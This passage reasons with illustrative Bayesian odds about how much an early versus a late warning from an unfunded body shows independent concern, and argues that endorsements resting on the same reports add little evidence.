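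A warning from an unfunded body is much stronger evidence of independent concern if it came early. Suppose, for illustration, that such a body had a 60 per cent chance of raising the concern by 2022 if the danger was obvious without the donors, but only a 10 per cent chance if the donors had to create the concern. A warning by 2022 would then favour the first explanation by six to one. By 2026, officials everywhere have read the grantees' reports and met their authors, so the chances might be 90 and 75 per cent, and agreement would favour the first explanation by only 1.2 to one. Someone who began with even odds would be about 86 per cent confident in the first explanation after the early warning, but only 55 per cent after the late one.

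If several late endorsements rest on the same reports, they also provide little more evidence than one would. An agency that has read those reports and disagrees with part of them has shown more independence than one that repeats them. The National Academies' doubts about pandemic design are therefore more informative than British ministers' agreement that the threat is growing.
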